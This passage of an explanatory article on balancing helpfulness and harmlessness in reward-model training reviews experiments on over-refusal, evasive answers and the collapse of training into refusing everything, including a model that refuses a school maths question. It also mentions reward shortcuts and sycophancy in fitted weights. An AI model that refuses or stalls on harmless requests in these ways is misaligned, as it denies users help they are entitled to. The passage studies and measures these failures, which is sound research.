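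Another check is to ask a judge, without giving it a rubric, whether the trained or untrained model's answer is better. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%, so this check couldn't show whether training had helped. People should review cases like these first, along with responses that the training judge passes but the held-out grader fails, and responses that one scorer rates very high and another very low.

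They should also read a random sample, because scorers that make the same mistake will agree. The sample has to be fairly large. Two experts who reviewed 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts for Plesner's team found no errors, but a judge that is wrong about 6% of the time would pass such a check about one time in twenty.

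## How the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness changes the trained model

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when the more helpful of two responses is also the more harmful. During training, a developer sees only that two scorers rank the responses in opposite order, which can happen even when both responses are acceptable. The right fix depends on why the scorers disagree.

### Four causes of conflict

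In one example from *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a user asks for a politician's home address. A response that starts to give the address scores 10.09 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness and 45.38 points lower on harmlessness. The two aims conflict here, and in a weighted sum the refusal scores higher unless helpfulness has more than about 4.5 times the weight of harmlessness.

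In another pair, a user wants help with a phishing website. Both responses refuse, but one also offers guidance on legitimate alternatives, which makes it far more helpful. The bare refusal scores higher on harmlessness, even though neither response helps with phishing.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The aims really conflict | A request for someone's home address | Decide how much each aim counts |
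| A scorer reacts to wording | A classifier flags a question about killing a computer process | Train the scorer on harmless texts with alarming words |
| The harmlessness scorer rates every refusal highly | A bare refusal beats a safe alternative | Add comparisons in which refusing is worse |
| Raters had no instructions on weighing the aims | Two raters label the same careful overview differently | Write a policy and label the responses again |

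The relative weights of helpfulness and safety need to change only when the two goals actually conflict. Lowering the safety weight might stop a model from refusing a harmless question about a computer process, but it would also make the model more willing to give out home addresses.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, show that a reward model trained only for harmlessness can learn mostly to prefer refusals, whether or not the request is harmful. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The harmlessness-only models chose correctly in 98.7% of the XSTest pairs that called for a refusal, but in only 5.8% of those that called for an answer, where guessing would get 50%.

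These models did beat the helpfulness-only models on tests where a polished answer ignores the instruction. On one such test, they chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 23% for the helpfulness-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. But the same models chose correctly in only 18% of ordinary, easy helpfulness comparisons, so they may simply have scored answers lower for looking helpful.

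Training one reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data only partly solved the problem. On average, the mixed models got right 62% of the harmlessness comparisons and 57% of the helpfulness comparisons that at least one specialised model had got right. All of these models are from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, which are tiny by current standards. Older work suggests that larger models handle mixed data better.

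### Anthropic's experiments in 2022

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, the crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the *more harmful* response. The researchers let them interpret both ideas as they saw fit, and nobody had to say how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

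The team then trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, each with 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because complying is usually the better response to an ordinary request and the worse one to a harmful request. To score both correctly, a model has to tell the two kinds of request apart.

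Larger models were better at combining helpfulness and harmlessness. Multiplying the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The exact mixture of data also mattered less for the larger models.

The trained policies still became evasive. Earlier in the project, many gave the same exaggerated answers to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness scores could still improve. Bai and colleagues suggest that harmlessness was easier to learn, because a policy only has to recognize a harmful request and answer "I can't answer that."

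The labels made this worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response, so the data taught the policy what to avoid but contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also planned to ask crowdworkers to pick the best response instead, so that a model could learn to explain its objection and perhaps dissuade the user.

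Anthropic pursued the same goal in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which starts with a model trained only to be helpful and uses AI feedback to make it harmless. *Constitutional AI* points out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. OpenAI's safe-completion training has a similar aim and rewards constructive refusals.

### Measuring over-refusal

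Researchers measure over-refusal by counting how often a model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous, as in XSTest, which was used in the SafeDPO comparison earlier. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds 580 prompts in which each unsafe prompt differs as little as possible from a harmless one. For example, one prompt is about strangling a tangled mess of Christmas lights and its counterpart is about strangling a person, so a model that refuses both is reacting to the word "strangling". The benchmark also distinguishes partial from full refusals, and a companion set tests longer conversations.

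A refusal rate doesn't show how consistent the refusals are. Two models might both refuse 10% of harmless prompts, but one might refuse the same prompts however they are worded, while the other's refusals depend on the phrasing. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) tests consistency by rewording each prompt without changing its intent and checking whether the model switches between answering and refusing.

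The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are detected. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a list of standard refusals and counts it as a refusal if the two are similar enough, whatever comes next. This method takes little compute, but it counts a response that apologizes and then answers the question as a refusal. It can also miss a long, evasive response that contains no standard phrase. On 913 difficult prompts from OR-Bench, a larger over-refusal benchmark, the refusal rate was 1.33% for the base model and 1.86% for the safety-trained one. The difference, about 12 refusals against 17, is too small to show that safety training had an effect.

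Over-refusal and safety scores mean little on their own, because a model can get a perfect over-refusal score by answering everything or a perfect safety score by refusing everything. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests together. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) reports refusals separately from safety and summarizes quality, safety and honesty with a harmonic mean. A model that scores 1 on safety and honesty but 0.1 on quality has a harmonic mean of 0.25, compared with an ordinary average of 0.7.

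Even then, the rates don't show how often ordinary users would be refused, because the benchmarks contain prompts chosen to cause mistakes. A random sample of real requests gives a better estimate. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* tests its models on both XSTest and 500 non-toxic requests from real conversations.

### What happens when the weight changes

With an ordinary combined reward, each new weight requires another training run. *Rewarded soups* (2023) avoids this by fine-tuning a separate copy of a model on each reward and then averaging the copies' parameters:

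$$\theta=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{help}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{harmless}}$$

Changing $\lambda$ shifts the balance without further training. The paper reports that these averages give good trade-offs across several kinds of task, and *Swiss-Knife* still uses the method as a baseline in 2026.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, changed the weight directly on three fairly recent models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Their experiment had these steps:

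1. Claude Opus 4.7 turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items. The researchers kept 89 that were useful in their experiments.
2. Each model ranked sets of responses according to the constitution, and the researchers fitted starting weights to its rankings.
3. They gave four helpfulness items extra weight. The settings were 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in units of the starting reward's standard deviation, and "infinite", where the other items only broke ties.
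4. For each of 1,000 risky prompts, the reward chose among up to four responses: two from an existing dataset, a toned-down version of the more harmful one, and a refusal.
5. The model learned to imitate the chosen responses.

A separate judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, then rated the trained models' answers to new prompts. As the helpfulness weight rose, all three models became more helpful and more harmful, even on types of harm that were not in the training data. Developers can therefore use the weight to control the trade-off. The experiment used only prompts on which the more helpful response was less safe, so it doesn't show whether a lower helpfulness weight also made the models refuse harmless questions.

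In a version of the experiment that also adjusted political lean, more weight on helpfulness had the side effect of making some models' answers more liberal. The effect was strongest in Gemma when the reward strongly favoured conservative arguments.

*Beyond Compromise* (2026) also found that responses became steadily more detailed and informative as the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness went from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1. But on many prompts the weight may hardly matter. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) shows a model refusing to write a sexually explicit scene at harmlessness weights of both 0.5 and 0.8. On a harmless request for personal advice, the model gave the same basic advice at both weights, in a slightly different tone. These are only examples, but they suggest that the weight mainly affects borderline requests.

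### When training tips into refusing

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* varied the mix of training prompts instead of a weight. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. They scored responses to harmful prompts only for safety and responses to harmless prompts only for helpfulness. With more harmful prompts, the model resisted more attacks, but it also refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts, and its reasoning was shorter.

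The model changed more drastically when they trained on harmful prompts alone. The reward soon stopped rising, the responses became much shorter, and the model refused even harmless requests. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a similar failure in a defence system trained only on attacks. The system learned to put a refusal at the start of the answer, which made Llama-3.1-70B refuse a school mathematics question about children chasing an ice cream truck.

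The kind of harmless prompt used in training also matters. The Qwen model refused less often, without becoming less safe, when its training included harmless prompts that looked dangerous. Ordinary requests alone may not teach a model which requests to refuse, because they are rarely borderline.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) also mixes harmful and harmless prompts to prevent this collapse. For harmful prompts, it rewards the model for considering unsafe possibilities in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. The idea is that a model can more easily tell an ambiguous request from a harmful one if it first works out what the harmful version would involve.

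Adding these two rewards and applying the total to the whole response made the model's reasoning more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and made its answers to those prompts less helpful. Applying one reward to the reasoning and the other to the answer solved this. The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, had the best balance between safety and avoiding over-refusal among the tested open models of its size.

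### Why the same weight gives different models

A weight can have a gradual or a sudden effect on a single prompt, depending on the KL penalty and the starting model. Suppose the policy can answer the keyless-entry question only with the flat refusal, B, or the protective overview, C. The reward is the helpfulness model's score plus $w$ times the safety log-odds. The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives these odds of refusing:

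$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(C)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{2.4\,w-3.5}{\beta}\right)$$

C leads by 3.5 points on helpfulness, and B leads by 2.4 on safety. The table shows how often the trained policy refuses.

| Starting model refuses | $\beta=1$, $w=1$ | $\beta=1$, $w=2$ | $\beta=0.1$, $w=1$ | $\beta=0.1$, $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 4% | 29% | 0% | 100% |
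| 50% of the time | 25% | 79% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% of the time | 75% | 97% | 0% | 100% |

With the strong KL penalty, the starting model affects the trained policy at least as much as the weight does. With the weak penalty, the policy switches almost completely from the overview to the refusal at a weight of about 1.5. Many GRPO implementations have no KL penalty, so developers who use them are likely to see sudden switches on individual prompts.

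The average over many prompts can still change smoothly, because the answer to each prompt switches at a different weight. In Gaebler's experiment, for example, raising the helpfulness weight could change the training answer to a prompt from a refusal to a toned-down answer, and then to a full one. A smooth curve may therefore mean that the model answers more questions, rather than answering each one a little more fully.

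A developer can also limit how far training moves the policy. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varied the helpfulness weight for Alpaca 7B while aiming for a KL divergence of 0.1. If 0.1 were the limit for a single prompt, a model that initially refused it 5% of the time could refuse it at most about 17% of the time after training, however large the safety weight. The paper's method improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness when the researchers picked the best of several answers, but not when they took a single one.

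The starting model affects which responses reinforcement learning can reach. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* first trained the model to imitate examples of safety reasoning. When this stage was short, the model's responses stayed varied, and reinforcement learning then produced a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness and a wider range of trade-offs between them. A longer first stage made the responses more uniform and narrowed that range.

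The spread of the scores also matters. Tanwar and Atanasova found that their mixed reward models gave scores closer to zero than the specialised ones, even when the mixed models ranked the responses correctly, so the two kinds of model would have different influence at the same weight.

The safety weight has no effect on prompts where every sampled response is equally unsafe, but the policy can still change. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that only the KL penalty and an optional bonus for variety then affect it. If these have strengths $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$, and the policy can reach only unsafe responses, training moves it towards

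$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

Suppose the starting model gives one of two unsafe answers 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the two strengths are equal, the trained model gives them 75% and 25% of the time, so its answers are more varied but no safer.

A weight that works on one prompt can also fail on a harder one, so a single weight for all prompts would have to suit the hardest. In the theoretical model of a main and an auxiliary reward described in the previous section, Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be before the shortcut takes over. If a serious attempt succeeds 70% of the time, the limit is 0.88 times the main weight, and at 55% it is 0.59 times. At success rates up to 20%, any positive auxiliary weight lets the shortcut take over, even if the starting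 model favours serious attempts. If the starting model favours the shortcut, this happens at success rates up to 45%.

### The cost to reasoning and other abilities

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this *safety tax* as the drop in reasoning performance from before to after safety training.

*Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training lowered accuracy on three benchmarks in models that had already been trained to reason. Training on immediate refusals made the models safer than training on SafeChain, a dataset of reasoned answers, but it also lowered their accuracy more. The earlier reasoning training had, in turn, made the models less safe. The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable when the two kinds of training are done one after the other.

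Other experiments found little or no loss of capability. In Bai's study, training for helpfulness and harmlessness made small models worse at standard language tasks, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples and performed about the same as before when it did. Training also improved the larger models' programming. In Gaebler's experiment, scores for knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable across the weights, although some trained models scored below their untrained versions. Each of those tests had only 200 questions, so a drop of a few points would be hard to detect.

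The content of the safety training probably explains part of the difference. A model that earns its reward with a short refusal gets little practice at reasoning. This fits both the larger loss from immediate refusals and the short responses after training on harmful prompts alone. Bai's team mixed in many helpfulness prompts, which may have protected the models' other abilities. Their tests predate reasoning models, so they don't show whether the same training would have preserved long chains of reasoning.

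Some methods try to limit how much safety training weakens a model's other abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training, and others that use safety examples with better or shorter reasoning. *SAVeR²*, which is designed to preserve general abilities, first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult prompts and trains on several rewards that can be checked automatically.

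### Who should set the balance

None of these methods can determine what the balance should be. Gaebler and colleagues argue that explicit weights make the choice easier to see and change, but that neither a constitution nor preference data can settle whose values a model should follow.

One answer is that the developer should decide and publish a policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both write rules for their models' behavior. With a single policy, people know whom to hold responsible, and the developer can use expert knowledge, for example about which laboratory details would help someone make a weapon. The policy can also protect people outside the conversation whom an answer might harm. The main objection is that a few people then make the choice for everyone. *Rewarded soups* gives "limiting the cultural hegemony of a few individuals" as one reason for building models that can reflect different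 preferences.

A developer could instead measure what the public wants. The best argument for this is that harmful answers and needless refusals both hurt the public. But ordinary preference data doesn't measure how people would balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai's crowdworkers judged the two in separate tasks, so the balance came from the mixture of data and prompts that the researchers chose.

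Preference data can also contain unwanted tendencies. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to Gemma's rankings, the weights rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution that Gemma was supposed to follow discourages it. Those rankings came from a model, but the researchers cite earlier findings that human judgments show the same tendency. A single weight also can't represent a divided public. If 60% of people want the model to refuse a question and 40% want a careful answer, following the majority leaves the minority without the answer they want.

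The third position is that users, or the businesses that build on a model, should be able to adjust the balance. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a model for trusted biologists in controlled research settings, which might provide information that a general assistant should withhold. *Swiss-Knife* changes the balance while the model generates text, and *Beyond Compromise* aims to follow priorities that users set. An adjustable balance suits people with different needs, but when a user turns safety down, someone else may get hurt. A public chatbot also usually can't verify that a user is a biologist, as a laboratory can with its staff.

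A developer can combine these positions by setting a minimum level of safety and letting others adjust the balance above it. In the running example with z-scores, the developer could rule out safety weights below 1.43, at which training encourages the theft instructions. A service for children could then choose a weight above 15.3, at which the refusal ranks first.
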